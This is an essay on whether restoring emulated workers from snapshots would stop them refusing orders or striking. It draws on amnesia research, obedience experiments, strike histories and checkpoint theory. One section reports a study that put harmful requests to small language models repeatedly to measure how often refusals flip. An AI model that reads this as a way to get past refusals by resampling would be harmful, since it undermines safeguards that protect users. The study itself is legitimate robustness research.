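Early in the twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient while shaking her hand. Later she was reluctant to shake his hand again but had no specific memory of the pinprick, according to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*. This was a single observation of one patient, but later researchers found similar effects in more careful experiments.

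Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, studied people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking. The patients saw photographs of two men and heard invented life stories that portrayed one as good and the other as bad. For example, the good man had saved someone's life, and the bad one had abused his wife (Olson, Heberlein and colleagues, 2013, *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions*). About 20 days later, the patients could recall almost nothing of the stories, but 78 percent preferred the good man. Their ratings of the two men were less extreme than those of people without amnesia.

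In several sessions held two hours to 20 days after the stories, 78 to 89 percent of the patients preferred the good man. Those figures match seven and eight patients out of nine, so the group was probably very small. If nine people chose by tossing a coin, seven or more would pick the good man about 9 percent of the time. The result for day 20 would be weak on its own, but the patients also favored the good man in the earlier sessions and in their ratings.

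In another experiment by Johnson and colleagues, patients with amnesia heard unfamiliar melodies and, five minutes later, said which they preferred from a mix of old and new ones. Hearing a melody before increased the patients' liking for it as much as it did for people without amnesia, even though the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard.

A study by Tranel and Damasio, which Olson and colleagues describe, resembles a workplace more closely. Over several days, one experimenter was consistently nice to a patient with extensive brain damage, another was neutral, and a third was curt and unfriendly. The patient did not consciously remember meeting any of them, but preferred the nice experimenter to the neutral one and the neutral one to the curt one. An employee with this kind of amnesia could come to dislike a bad manager without remembering anything the manager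 had done.

This happens because the brain has several kinds of memory, and amnesia impairs only some of them. Hamann (1995) tested priming, in which having seen something before makes it easier to identify later. Priming was normal in amnesic patients, except that those with Korsakoff's syndrome did worse when the images were very small. Hamann concluded that priming does not depend on the brain structures damaged in amnesia. According to Neuronline's *totally cerebral think pop culture gets amnesia right*, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that people who could not remember what had happened to them could still learn skills, such as working a lock or solving a puzzle.

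People without brain damage also keep impressions after forgetting where they came from. In an experiment by Somerville and colleagues, healthy adults saw faces paired with phrases such as "Bob is a deadbeat dad". Two weeks later, faces that had been paired with emotional phrases produced more activity in the right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, than faces paired with neutral ones. This happened whether or not participants could recall the phrase. The effect in amnesic patients is therefore probably not just a product of their injuries.

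### Feelings that outlast their cause

A mood can also persist after the memory of its cause has gone. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) showed sad and funny film clips to five patients with severe damage to the hippocampus. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, the sad clips included a funeral scene, and the patients saw the funny clips on a different day. The researchers tested the patients' memory five to ten minutes after the clips ended and asked about their mood several times over the next half hour.

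National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the five patients remembered very little of the clips, while five healthy people recalled six to eight times as many details. But all five patients stayed happy or sad for at least half an hour. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and could not remember a single detail afterwards, yet her sadness lasted well over half an hour.

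Sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the healthy group. Feinstein suggests that the patients could not deal with the feeling because they did not know where it came from. One patient said, "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why". The psychologist Merel Kindt called the data strong but pointed out that the researchers could have tested this explanation by telling the patients why they were sad.

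Other groups have produced similar results. Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 people who had probable Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age. Four patients could recall nothing about the films. According to Discover, all four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still did 30 minutes later.

*Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* included anger, which is more relevant to a worker's protest. Twenty people with Korsakoff's syndrome and 20 healthy people listened to four stories meant to provoke anger, fear, sadness or happiness. After 30 minutes the patients remembered the stories very poorly, but their emotions were as strong as those of the healthy group. The strength of a patient's emotions was unrelated to how much the patient remembered. These experiments followed people for only about half an hour, so they can't show whether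 anger would last long enough to affect someone's work the next day.

GA spent Friday nights at his family's home and returned to his residential unit on Saturdays, and he usually described these visits cheerfully and in much the same words. Once, his therapist asked whether he was unhappy with anything about them. GA said he wanted to stay until Sunday. He had asked his father and the staff, and they had told him it was impossible. He added that if he got angry, they might stop the visits altogether, though he agreed that nobody had threatened this. Then he broke down and wept.

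Of these cases, this comes closest to a suppressed protest. GA moved to the unit after his operation, so he must have learned about the arrangement when he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He may have learned to fear complaining in the same way, but he could also have worked out the danger during the conversation. Moore and Turnbull note that some of what he said may have been mildly confabulated, meaning he filled gaps in his memory with invented details without realising it. Still, anyone who heard only his usual account of the weekend would have thought he was content.

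### What restoration removes that amnesia leaves

Suppose a manager gives the same unpleasant order every morning to a worker with amnesia and to an emulated worker whose owner restores it every night from the same snapshot. Neither remembers the previous mornings. After a few weeks, the worker with amnesia may still have become wary of the manager, much as Claparède's patient became wary of his hand. The emulated worker will be as willing on the hundredth morning as on the first, because restoring it also undoes its implicit learning.

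The studies of lasting dislike therefore can't show that a restored worker would gradually become harder to manage. If resistance comes from repeated bad treatment, restoration should prevent it better than amnesia does. Restoration also removes a restraint on the owner. Feinstein warned that neglect by nursing-home staff could leave patients sad and lonely even if they forgot the reason. A person with amnesia who is treated badly every day may eventually become withdrawn or hostile, and other people may notice. A worker restored every night could suffer just as much each day but would show no sign of it the next morning.

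The woman who kept writing about her sister is a better guide than Claparède's patient to what happens with a concern that was already in the snapshot. Her case suggests that the same concerns can return when a person starts again from much the same memories in much the same situation. If the worker's objection to the order was already in the snapshot, the owner should expect to hear it each morning.

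People sometimes come to dislike an option more after rejecting it, so a worker who has refused once might become more firmly opposed. Forgetting the refusal, through either amnesia or restoration, may weaken that opposition. In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014), healthy volunteers rated 120 holiday destinations, chose between pairs they had rated about equally, and rated all the destinations again. In a group of 24 who received no reminder of their choices, preferences shifted towards the chosen destinations and away from the rejected ones, but only for choices they remembered.

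An earlier report had found such a shift in amnesic patients, who could not have remembered choosing. But Salti and colleagues point out that most studies before 2010 did not control for a statistical flaw. A first rating is only a rough measure of what someone likes, and the choice that follows gives more information about it. A second rating will therefore tend to agree with the choice even if the person's preferences have not changed. Salti and colleagues controlled for this, so their result is more reliable, though choosing a holiday is very different from defying an employer. If refusals work the same way, a restored worker would keep its original objection but lose any extra firmness it gained from refusing.

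Amnesia resembles the deletion of selected memories more closely than it resembles restoring a snapshot. Suppose an owner deleted a worker's memory of a quarrel with its manager but missed the dislike it caused. Much like the Korsakoff patients, the worker would have an opinion of someone without knowing where it came from. It might also stay upset for longer, if Feinstein is right that sadness is harder to deal with when its cause is unknown. An owner who also wanted to remove the worker's feelings about the quarrel would do better to restore a snapshot from before it happened.

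That snapshot could still contain dislikes that the worker doesn't know about. If the manager had been curt with it for weeks before the quarrel, the worker might have forgotten each incident and still have become wary. If the owner asked about complaints before saving the snapshot, the worker could honestly say it had none. The owner might learn more by adapting Johnson and colleagues' method and asking the worker which of two managers it would rather work for.

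## Experiments on whether the same order meets the same refusal

An owner who restores a worker gets the same person back and can change only the situation: the order, who gives it, who else is present and what the worker hears about it. A small change might prevent the next refusal if refusals come mostly from the situation, but the owner should expect the same refusal again if they come mostly from the person. Psychologists have tested the effect of the situation by giving one order to many people under different conditions. They have also given the same people the same choice many times to see how consistent their answers are.

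### Milgram's obedience experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on refusing orders. Participants thought they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock whenever the man made a mistake, and to raise the voltage each time until it reached 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram counted a participant as obedient if he continued to 450 volts.

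Milgram tried 23 versions of his obedience experiment, most with 40 people and some with only 20. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets and analysed 21 of the versions together. In the baseline version, the participant heard the actor cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 people obeyed.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
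|---|---:|---:|
| Someone else presses the switch; the participant only reads out the questions | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Actor sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the actor's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
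| A friend or relative receives the shocks | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Some differences between versions are probably due to chance. Milgram ran one version twice with the same script but different actors, and 26 of 40 people obeyed the first time and 20 of 40 the second. Most of the other rows differ from the baseline by more than that. Haslam and colleagues found that eight features of the situation independently affected obedience. The strongest were whether the experimenter gave explicit orders and whether fellow teachers refused. By a rough statistical measure, all the features they examined together accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in who obeyed. The rest must come from differences between people, chance, or details that nobody recorded.

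Each participant took part only once, so these figures don't show how often the same person would refuse again. In the baseline version, 37.5 percent of people refused at some point. Milgram's results are equally consistent with 37.5 percent of people refusing every time and with everyone having a 37.5 percent chance of refusing on any given day. In the first case, an owner who restored a refuser and repeated the order would never succeed. In the second, the owner would succeed on the next attempt five times out of eight.

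The experiments are more informative about changed conditions. At baseline 15 of 40 people refused, but only three of 40 did when someone else pressed the switch. If the two groups were alike, at most three of the 15 baseline refusers would still have refused when they no longer had to press the switch themselves. At least 12 of them, or 80 percent, would have gone along, though with groups this small the true figure could be a good deal lower. By the same reasoning, at least 21 of the 25 people who obeyed at baseline would have stopped if two colleagues had refused beside them.

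The people who only read out the questions did not carry out the order that others had refused. The shocks continued because someone else was willing to give them. An owner could divide a worker's job in the same way, but would still need somebody to do the part the worker objects to.

### Doubts about Milgram's figures

Milgram's experimenter had a script of four prompts for people who hesitated. Haslam and colleagues note that he often went beyond it in the tape recordings, and that many participants doubted the set-up was real. A participant who suspected a trick and continued to 450 volts was not obeying an order to hurt anyone. People can show physical signs of stress even when a set-up is obviously fake, as Caspar (2021) points out in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, so the participants' visible stress doesn't show that they believed in the shocks,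 although some researchers argue that it does.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) draws on archival research to argue that Milgram kept adjusting the procedure to produce high compliance and then reported the results selectively. This is a serious objection to treating the baseline rate as a fact about human nature. The objection is weaker here, because an owner with a snapshot could make the same kind of adjustments on purpose. If the archival account is right, Milgram found a version in which most people obeyed after repeatedly changing the situation.

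Psychologists still disagree about why participants obeyed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several explanations, including reluctance to defy an authority openly and the tendency to continue something already begun. If the second is right, restoring a worker to the start could work against the owner, because the worker would lose the momentum from earlier steps as well as the memory of refusing.

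*Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) describes a partial repeat of the experiment, run in 2006 with 70 adults. To protect participants, Burger stopped at 150 volts, when they first heard the actor protest. In Milgram's experiments, 79 percent of those who went past that point had continued to the end. Burger's participants obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's had 45 years earlier. The overall rate therefore seems fairly stable when the situation stays much the same, but this doesn't show whether any one person would respond the same way twice.

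Burger found that participants who watched another person refuse obeyed as often as those who saw no refusal. Milgram had found an effect, possibly because he used two refusing colleagues and Burger used one.

According to The Psychologist, Burger's participants were less likely to comply the more the experimenter's prompt sounded like an order, and everyone who heard that they had no choice refused. However, only people who had already resisted the milder prompts heard that last prompt, so they might have refused whatever the experimenter said next.

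### The same order, eighty times

Caspar designed an experiment in which the shocks were real and the same person received the same order repeatedly. Volunteers came in pairs and took turns giving each other mildly painful shocks. An experimenter in another room gave each of them 64 orders to shock and 32 orders not to. Only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed in Caspar's earlier experiments, so this time Caspar tested several conditions that might produce more refusals.

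In Caspar's experiment with 179 volunteers, those given no reason for the experiment refused 43.3 percent of the orders to shock, and those given a scientific reason refused 20.4 percent. If the two groups were alike, no more than about 47 percent of the first group's refusals would have occurred if they had also heard the reason. Money had a similar effect. Unpaid volunteers refused 45.4 percent of the orders, and those paid five cents a shock refused 25.1 percent. Some volunteers also had a session in which they could choose freely whether to shock. They gave shocks in 32 percent of those trials, compared with 68 percent under orders.

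Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says "No!"*, come closest to measuring recurrence in people. They adapted Caspar's design for a brain scanner and gave 56 people two sessions, each with 80 orders to shock and 40 orders not to. This time the person they were ordered to shock was working with the researchers and felt no pain, but the participants did not know that. Nobody had refused in trial runs, so the researchers told participants beforehand that they did not have to follow the instructions. They would probably have obeyed more often without that permission.

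A few of the 56 participants never refused an order to give a shock. In each session, 14 refused more than 90 percent of the time. The rest refused some orders and obeyed others. People generally behaved the same way in both sessions, and the overall rate of refusal did not change.

A worker who refuses more than 90 percent of the time would take more than ten attempts, on average, to comply once, while one who refuses half the time would probably comply within an attempt or two. After a single refusal, the owner could not tell which of these groups its worker belonged to.

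The participants also remembered their earlier answers. Some may have kept refusing in order to stay consistent, and others may have refused because they felt they had already given too many shocks. A restored worker would have neither reason, so its refusals could be either more or less regular than theirs.

### Which people refused

Measured traits predict refusal only weakly. Caspar found that people who cared less about authority and moral purity refused more often, as did people who felt more responsible for the shocks. The correlations were about 0.3, so each accounted for less than a tenth of the differences between people. Identifying with the experimenter made no clear difference. Burger found some evidence that concern for others and a desire for control affected how people responded. Sex seems to matter little. In Milgram's version with women, 26 of 40 obeyed, and Burger found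 no difference between men and women.

Occupation may matter more. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, gave the same task to 53 Belgian officer cadets, who refused less often than the civilians. Six still refused more than 90 percent of the orders to shock, and every cadet refused at least one. Military training might make people more obedient, but the academy might also attract people who are already obedient.

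An owner who wanted a worker unlikely to refuse would therefore learn little from a personality questionnaire and more from giving the order to a copy of the snapshot.

### Everyday choices, repeated

Economists have studied repeated choices for longer, usually with gambles. In 1969 Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, and many did not always choose the same gamble from a given pair. Many other experiments, including Hey and Orme's in 1994, found the same thing.

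In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested how much this depends on the question. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries and repeated each question several times, with other questions in between. Over three identical repetitions, 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Nearly all the changes came on four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. On each of these, 39 to 51 percent of the students changed their answer at least once, compared with at most 6 percent on the six easier questions.

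These figures cover three answers, but an owner who repeats an order once gets only two. If three answers to a two-way choice are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs differ. The chance that two answers differ is therefore two-thirds of the reported figure, or 26 to 34 percent for the hard questions and at most 4 percent for the easy ones. Similarly, in survey experiments by Jenke and King, reported by PPC Land in 2026, about a quarter of people changed their answer to a yes-or-no question when it came up again later in the same survey.

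Some of the variation was deliberate. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked a question three times in a row and told the students so, 71 percent still gave different answers at least once. Most of those students said they had done so on purpose, typically to spread their risk. A restored worker that doesn't know about the other attempts has no reason to spread its risk across them. It also starts each attempt in the same mood and equally tired, while the students' mood and attention could change between questions. For both reasons, a restored worker might reverse its choices less often than people do.

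Higher stakes did not make the students more consistent. With ten times as much money at stake, half of them still varied their answers to a hard question asked three times in a row. In another short experiment, students chose between ways of dividing money among participants, and 42 percent varied their choices. This is closer to a refusal because the choice affects other people, but nobody was ordering the students to do anything.

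### Language models restarted from the same state

A language model can begin the same conversation many times without memory of earlier attempts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small language models, 20 times each. The attempts differed only in the random numbers and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. A separate model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

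For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all have the same label. But on average, 93.8 to 96.5 percent of the answers to a request had the same label, and most of the answers were refusals, so a model that refused a request once would usually refuse it again.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so its answers to a repeated request should be identical, but the labels on those answers changed over five attempts for 5 to 12 percent of requests. At the highest temperature tested, they changed for 13 to 24 percent. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling. Two labelling models agreed on only 89.1 percent of the answers they both judged, so the true rates of change are probably somewhat lower.

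As with the students, the answers varied most when the right choice was debatable. In one model, agreement between answers fell below 80 percent for 89 percent of requests for copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The four models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may be more consistent or less so. A model's refusal of a request may also work differently from a person's refusal of an order, but an owner would use the same method to measure how often an emulated worker's refusal recurs.

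### How often a refusal might recur

These results suggest that if an owner repeated an order unchanged, the worker would plausibly refuse again about 65 percent to nearly 100 percent of the time. The low end comes from the hard lottery questions, which people answered the same way twice 66 to 74 percent of the time. The high end comes from the easy questions and from the participants who refused more than 90 percent of the orders to shock. The rate would be near the top of the range for the accountant who would never sign false accounts and near the bottom for a worker who could hardly decide. It could fall below the range for a worker that, for instance, would normally comply nine times out of ten and happened to refuse the first time.

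About half the students never changed their answer to a given hard question, so an average of 70 percent would not mean that every worker had a 30 percent chance of complying on the next attempt. Repeated attempts would succeed quickly with some workers and perhaps never with others.

If the owner changes the conditions, refusals could recur at almost any rate. Milgram's results suggest that no more than about 20 percent would recur if someone else did the worst part of the job. Other changes, such as seating the worker beside colleagues who refuse, could make a refusal almost certain to recur. A few people may refuse under any conditions, since three of 40 refused even when they only had to read out questions.

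None of these experiments tested whether an emulated person would refuse the same order again after being restored. Milgram's participants met their situation once, Tricoche and colleagues' participants remembered every earlier order, and the language models started afresh but are not copies of anyone. Patients with amnesia come closer because their memory is impaired, but the experiment with them tested choices between snacks, not responses to orders. All the human participants were also volunteers who could go home afterwards, and their sessions lasted a few hours at most. The results are therefore least useful for predicting whether a worker who began a project willingly and refused after three months would refuse again.

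## What happened when resisting workforces were replaced

Restoring one worker undoes a refusal only if nobody else was involved. Suppose twenty emulated workers have shared a project for three months when three of them organise a strike. The owner could return those three to day 0, but the other seventeen would remember the plan and the reasons for it, and could explain both to them in an afternoon. To undo the strike, the owner would probably have to restore all twenty, losing sixty worker-months of learning instead of nine.

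All twenty snapshots would have to come from the same moment, or one worker might remember a conversation that another had not yet had. The owner would also have to hide three months of messages and shared notes, and stop outsiders from mentioning the strike. Some of those outsiders might be human customers or another firm's workers, whom the owner could not restore.

### Teams that start and end together

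If Hanson is right about how emulations will work, restoring a group could be fairly easy in some jobs. Where employers need many similar workers, he expects them to create whole teams at once, whose members would end or retire together, almost never split up, and mostly socialise with one another. An owner could save such a team as a single snapshot, and few outsiders would know what had happened inside it. In more specialised jobs, he expects colleagues to coordinate less about when they start and retire, so restoring some of them would more often leave others who remembered the dispute.

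Even if a team were self-contained, other copies of its members would exist elsewhere. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust each other more than identical twins do today, and clans to negotiate over labour for their members. A clan could keep a record of each strike and tell the restored copies about it. To prevent this, the owner would have to control every copy of every team member, or cut the team off from the copies outside it.

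A team may also start organising again sooner than any one member would. Suppose each of the twenty workers independently has a 5 percent chance per month of trying to organise the others. The chance that at least one of them tries within a month is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the owner left whoever started the last strike out of the restored team, the chance would fall only to 62 percent. These numbers are invented, and many attempts to organise come to nothing. But if most of the team shares a grievance, removing the ringleader will do little to prevent another attempt.

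Nobody has restored a team of emulated workers from a snapshot, but employers have replaced striking workforces. The replacements had no part in the dispute and do the same jobs under much the same conditions, so their behaviour gives some idea of how much of the resistance came from those conditions.

### The 1981 air traffic controllers' strike

The largest American case began on 3 August 1981, when members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) stopped work. They worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and federal law barred them from striking. According to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*, union leaders had agreed in June to a contract that would have raised wages by up to 11 percent, but the members rejected it. *Remembering the Strike that Defined the Future of Labor and Aviation* (2017), published by NATCA, the union that later succeeded PATCO,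 lists the strikers' demands as safer working conditions, reliable equipment, adequate staffing, and fair rules on work and pay.

Nearly 12,300 controllers, about three-quarters of the workforce, walked out. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. The Los Angeles Times article *Air Traffic Controllers Vote 2-1 to Form a New Union* reports that 954 returned and the government fired the other 11,345. The government then banned the FAA from rehiring them, and in October the federal labour relations authority stripped PATCO of its right to represent controllers.

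The FAA kept aircraft flying with a stopgap workforce of about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 military controllers, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*. Within two days they had brought traffic back to 75 percent of its normal level. The FAA began hiring permanent replacements on 17 August.

Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. The FAA first expected it to take two years, according to Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, but did not finish until mid-1992. The best figures for the early years come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Serious Problems Concerning the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1986) compared staffing before the strike with staffing four years later.

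| | Before the strike | 1985 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully qualified controllers | 13,205 | 8,315 |
| Trainee controllers | 3,039 | 4,217 |
| Overtime hours in the fiscal year | 377,000 | 908,000 |
| Flights handled in six months at the 74 main facilities | 26 million | 28 million |

By late 1985, about 13,400 recruits had entered the FAA's academy. The FAA had planned to lose 35 percent of recruits during training, but it lost about half, either at the academy or at their first posting. Experienced teachers were scarce, and one controller who had been fully qualified for only eight months was already training a second student. Overtime cost about $28 million in 1985. The FAA told Congress that using overtime judiciously was cheaper than returning to the old staffing levels, so some of the shortage was deliberate.

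### The complaints that returned

In 1985 GAO sent questionnaires to about 4,500 controllers, 1,000 supervisors and the managers of the 74 main facilities, and 75 percent replied. Among radar controllers, 70 percent said they had to handle too much traffic at peak times, and over 60 percent said they worked too long without a break at those times. GAO had not asked about management, but it received almost 1,300 comments on the subject, and about 92 percent of them were negative. People with a complaint are more likely to add a comment, so that figure probably overstates the discontent.

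GAO repeated the survey three years later, and *Serious Problems Continue to Trouble the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1989) found little overall change. 43 percent of controllers described their morale as low and 29 percent as high. They complained of too few qualified staff, too much traffic and unreliable equipment, and these complaints closely resembled the strikers' in 1981. Most managers agreed that there were too few fully qualified controllers, but only 4 percent thought morale was low and only 5 percent thought controllers handled too much traffic. An owner who relied on managers like these might not restore a team until it was close to striking.

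The controllers also formed a new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). In June 1987 they voted for it by 7,494 to 3,275, with a turnout of 84 percent. The aviation trade article *Control issues 25 years after Patco strike* (AIN, 2006) treats the new union as proof that the causes of the strike remained.

That conclusion is plausible, but this case doesn't test it cleanly, because the replacements worked under worse conditions than the strikers had. The 74 main facilities handled about 40 percent more flights per controller, counting trainees, in 1985 than before the strike. The firings themselves caused much of the increase. An owner who restored a team would avoid this kind of shortage, because the team would have as many workers as before, all as skilled as they were in the snapshot.

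The workforce also included about 3,400 fully qualified controllers who had stayed at work through the strike. They remembered PATCO and could tell the new recruits about it. An owner who restored only some members of a team would face the same problem.

The new controllers voted for a union, which was legal, but unlike the old ones they did not strike. According to NATCA (2017), one of the union's leaders said during the campaign that its goals and methods were different from those of the past. Every controller knew what had happened to the strikers, which may have deterred them from striking. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (1995) found that American unions in the 1980s struck less often when the risk of replacement was higher. It estimated that a ban on replacement workers would have raised the share of negotiations that led to a strike by 3 percentage points,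 or 30 percent. A restored team would not remember any such warning it had received after the snapshot.

### Defective tyres from Decatur

The controllers' case shows what replacements complained about but gives little evidence of how well they worked. A tyre factory in Decatur, Illinois, provides better evidence. In January 1994 its owner, Bridgestone/Firestone, demanded that staff move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts rotating between day and night, and that new employees accept 30 percent less pay. The contract ran out in April, and the workers went on strike in July. The company hired replacements almost at once.

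By May 1995 the plant had 1,048 replacements and 371 permanent workers. The union, which had spent its strike fund, then offered to return to work without conditions. The company imposed its last offer, kept the replacements and recalled the strikers gradually. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

In 2000 the company recalled 14.4 million tyres because the tread could peel off at speed. The recall and the lawsuits that followed made much confidential data public. Krueger and Mas (2004), in *Strikes, Scabs, and Tread Separations*, used the data to test whether the dispute had affected the tyres. As their 2002 working paper describes, they sorted 2,597 claims for damage or injury by the factory and year in which the tyre was made. They then compared tyres made at Decatur before, during and after the dispute with tyres from two other factories that made the same size. This comparison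 controls for problems that affected all the company's tyres, such as a poor design.

Adjusted for the tyres' age, production volume and other differences, Decatur's claims rate for tyres made during the dispute was about 4.4 times what it would otherwise have been. Complaints collected separately by a government safety agency showed a similar pattern, as did the company's laboratory tests, which ran tyres at increasing speed until they failed. In those tests, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute failed about 17 miles sooner than the comparison predicted. Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths.

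The timing of the defects does not fit well with the obvious explanation, which is that inexperienced replacements caused them. A retired Decatur worker did say that it takes two years to become a good tyre builder.

| When the tyres were made | Who was making them | Complaints relative to output |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1994 | The original staff, facing the company's demands | High |
| July 1994 to early 1995 | Replacements, managers and staff who had crossed the picket line | Relatively low |
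| Late 1995 to mid-1996 | Replacements and returning strikers, side by side | Highest |

Complaints about the tyres rose before any replacements arrived and rose again when the strikers came back. If inexperience had been the main cause, the worst tyres should have come from the first months of the strike, when the replacements were newest. Krueger and Mas suspect friction between the strikers and the replacements, or the accumulated effect of the dispute.

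The researchers could not prove that resentment caused the defects. They had to estimate monthly output from annual figures, and a former president of the local union disputes that large numbers of strikers had returned before December 1996. Inspectors may also have become less strict in late 1995. Even if resentment was the cause, the data cannot show who made the bad tyres. The returning strikers may have been angry, and the union said supervisors gave them the hardest jobs on the worst machines. Or the replacements may have worked badly beside people who hated them.

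### Restoring the Decatur workforce

Suppose the Decatur workers had been emulations, and the company had responded to the strike by restoring them all from snapshots taken in December 1993. They would have come back skilled and without resentment. The company would not have needed replacements, so the mixture of people that produced the worst tyres would never have existed.

The company would still have wanted 12-hour shifts and lower pay for new staff. When it made those demands of the original workforce, complaints about the tyres rose within months, before anyone went on strike. The same people would probably have reacted much the same way again. If the company had dropped its demands to avoid this, it would not have needed to restore anyone.

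It could also have imposed the new terms at once. As far as the restored workers knew, they would have gone to bed on an 8-hour shift and woken up on a 12-hour one. They might have resented that more than the original demands, because nobody had consulted them.

### Machines built during a long dispute

A dispute at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, is a better test of whether experienced staff do worse work when they are resentful. Its contract with the United Auto Workers ran out in September 1991, and the company refused to match the terms a competitor had accepted. Workers went on strike in November and returned without a contract in April 1992, after Caterpillar threatened to replace them permanently. For the next two years, the union told its members to follow orders exactly and show no initiative. A second strike lasted from June 1994 to December 1995. In 1998 the workers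 accepted almost the same terms the company had been offering all along.

*Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production* (Mas, 2008) used auction prices to test whether the machines' quality had fallen. The 2007 version draws on records of more than 48,000 used Caterpillar machines sold between 1994 and 2002. Caterpillar built many models both in the United States, where most production came from unionised plants, and abroad. Mas could therefore compare American and foreign machines of the same model, build year and sale year, and see how the price gap changed during the dispute.

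American machines built before or after the dispute sold for slightly more than foreign ones. Machines built during the dispute lost about 5 percent of their value relative to the foreign machines, or roughly $4,000 each. They were also about 30 percent more likely to come up for auction again. With around 100,000 machines affected, Mas puts the total loss at $400 million or more.

The discount applied to machines from nearly every year of the dispute, including the two years between the strikes when the regular staff were at work. Mas concludes that replacements and office staff cannot have been the only cause. Neither this study nor the one on tyres estimates how much of the damage came from inexperience, but both found that people who knew their jobs well also did poor work.

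Poor work of this kind would be a problem for an owner who restores workers only when they visibly resist. Caterpillar did see some signs of it in July 1992, three months after the first strike ended, when the manager of its plant in Aurora, Illinois, wrote that quality that month was the poorest in the plant's history. But many of the faults appeared only after buyers had used the machines for years. By the time an owner noticed such faults, a snapshot from before the trouble could be several years old, and restoring it would erase everything the workers had learned since.

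The owner might also decide that poor work was worth accepting. Mas estimates that Caterpillar saved about $500 million in wages during the dispute, and about $1.4 billion in the long run if its pay stayed below its competitor's. These savings probably exceeded what it lost through poor quality and missed sales, though Mas could not estimate how many customers it lost for good.

### Putting the same people back

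Unlike the replacements in these disputes, a restored worker is the same person who resisted, which is probably a disadvantage for the owner. The new controllers had chosen to take the jobs of people the government had just fired, so they were presumably less inclined to strike than the strikers had been. If they developed similar complaints within four years, a restored team of the original strikers might well do so sooner.

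GAO's *The Air Traffic Control Work Force Opposes Rehiring Fired Controllers* (1986) reports that only about 500 of the strikers won their jobs back on appeal between August 1981 and January 1985. They needed four to six months to requalify, while new recruits needed about three years to qualify. About half of their colleagues said morale had suffered when they returned, but the effect faded, and fewer than one in ten thought the returning controllers had made the system less safe.

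These controllers remembered the strike. They may not have been typical strikers, because they had won their appeals after officials found their dismissals improper. GAO was studying whether to rehire more of the fired controllers, not whether they would strike again. Its survey found that 94 percent of the fired controllers were interested in returning. Someone who has struck may therefore be willing to start work again, as a team restored to day 0 would be.

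Restoration would also erase what a workforce learns from losing. Mas suggests that the Caterpillar dispute lasted so long because neither side knew how much the delay was costing the other. On this account, the union gave in only when it was clear that the company could hold out longer. Workers restored to their 1991 state would not know that, and might be ready to fight for another six years. They might infer some of it from their empty savings, but the company would know exactly how long they had lasted the first time.

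## What repeated restoration costs in work and learning

A restored worker forgets what it learned about the job as well as what it learned from the dispute. An owner who returns a worker from day 90 to day 0 loses the skill and knowledge it gained in those three months, along with any unfinished work that existed only in its mind, such as a half-formed design. Somebody also has to brief the worker on what has changed.

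### How often to save

Computer engineers have a standard way to limit the loss of unfinished work. A long calculation may crash at any time, so the program regularly saves a snapshot, which engineers call a checkpoint, and resumes from the latest one after a crash. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the best interval as roughly

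τ = √(2δM)

where δ is the time it takes to save and M is the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share δ/τ of the running time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so repeated work takes up a further share τ/2M. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives the formula.

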